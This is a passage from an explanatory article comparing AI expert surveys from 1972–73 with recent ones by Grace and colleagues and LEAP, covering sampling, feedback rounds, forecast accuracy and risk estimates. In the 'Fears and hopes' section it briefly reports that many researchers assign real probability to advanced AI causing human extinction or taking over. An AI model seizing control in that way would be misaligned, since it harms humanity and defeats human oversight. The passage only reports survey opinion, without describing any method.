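Grace and colleagues sought participants among people who had published at six leading AI venues in 2022. AI Impacts found email addresses for 20,066 of them, and 2,778 people took part, about one for every seven addresses. Most groups responded at similar rates, but *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns that expert surveys may attract too many people who are optimistic about the field. A sample of thousands gives a much better picture of what AI researchers believe than a panel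 of 41, but a larger sample doesn't make the researchers better at forecasting. Grace and colleagues acknowledged that their participants were experts in AI research, not in prediction.

Unlike the organisers of the 1973 study, Grace and colleagues included no feedback round. LEAP's organisers sometimes repeat a question months later, after AI has changed. For example, panelists rated AI's likely impact by 2040 in summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, on a scale where credit cards are a 7, electricity is an 8 and agriculture is a 9. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06. Panelists could have looked up the earlier results, but they had also seen nine months of new AI systems, so the change doesn't measure group influence.

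### Fears and hopes

In the 2023 survey, between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would cause human extinction or something equally bad. About half of those who answered Michie's 1972 poll called the risk of an AI takeover substantial or overwhelming. The shares are similar, but a takeover would not necessarily cause extinction, and nobody knows what probability Michie's respondents would have called substantial.

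LEAP's survey of the public can be used to test Sackman's claim that experts and laypeople often answer alike. LEAP found that 57.5% of experts and 42.0% of the public expected AI to have a positive overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years. But 68.4% of experts and 66.7% of the public expected people to become worse at forming meaningful relationships, a worry the 1973 researchers had about machines that offered companionship. Including the public in 1973 might therefore have changed the answers to some questions but not others.

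Some newer survey questions are about what people should do about AI. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI. The 1973 panel rated the desirability of particular products and their consequences, which is a narrower question.

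### Recent forecasts have been too cautious

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. AI experts did better than superforecasters, but both groups expected AI to advance more slowly than it did. Leaders of AI companies were mostly a little too optimistic.

An earlier LEAP survey had a similar result. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert forecast that the best AI score on a set of hard programming problems would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. After seeing new results, the institute concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress. These errors in short-term forecasts do not show that the experts' dates for AGI are also too late, but they weaken the assumption that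 AI experts are always too optimistic.

### Did the 1973 study influence later surveys?

The Delphi study came decades before these surveys and shares some features with them, but the surveys' designers could have arrived at those features independently. For example, anyone who finds "human-level AI" too vague might think of asking about specific tasks.

On 30 May 2016, the Association for Computing Machinery's digital library listed one citation of the paper by Firschein and colleagues. The library does not cover every journal article or web page, so the true number may be higher, but one is very few for a paper almost 43 years old. Muehlhauser and AI Impacts later used the paper as a convenient source for Michie's results, but neither discussed the dates that the paper's own panel had given for products.

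Katja Grace is the clearest link between the 1973 paper and later surveys. Grace wrote about the duplicate entry in January 2015, then led surveys of AI researchers in 2016 and 2023, so at least one later survey designer knew of the paper. Yet Grace and colleagues began the list of previous AI expert surveys in their 2025 article with one from 2009, and cited neither Michie nor the Delphi paper.

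*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) states that little work had systematically mapped what experts and the public believed about AI. The major expert surveys named in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* are all recent too.

By contrast, the influence of Grace's 2016 survey is easy to trace. Grace and colleagues said they reused most of its questions in 2022 and 2023, which let them compare the answers. They found that the predicted dates for 15 of the 18 tasks from 2016 had moved later. Making the same comparison for the 1973 products would require a later survey that included them.
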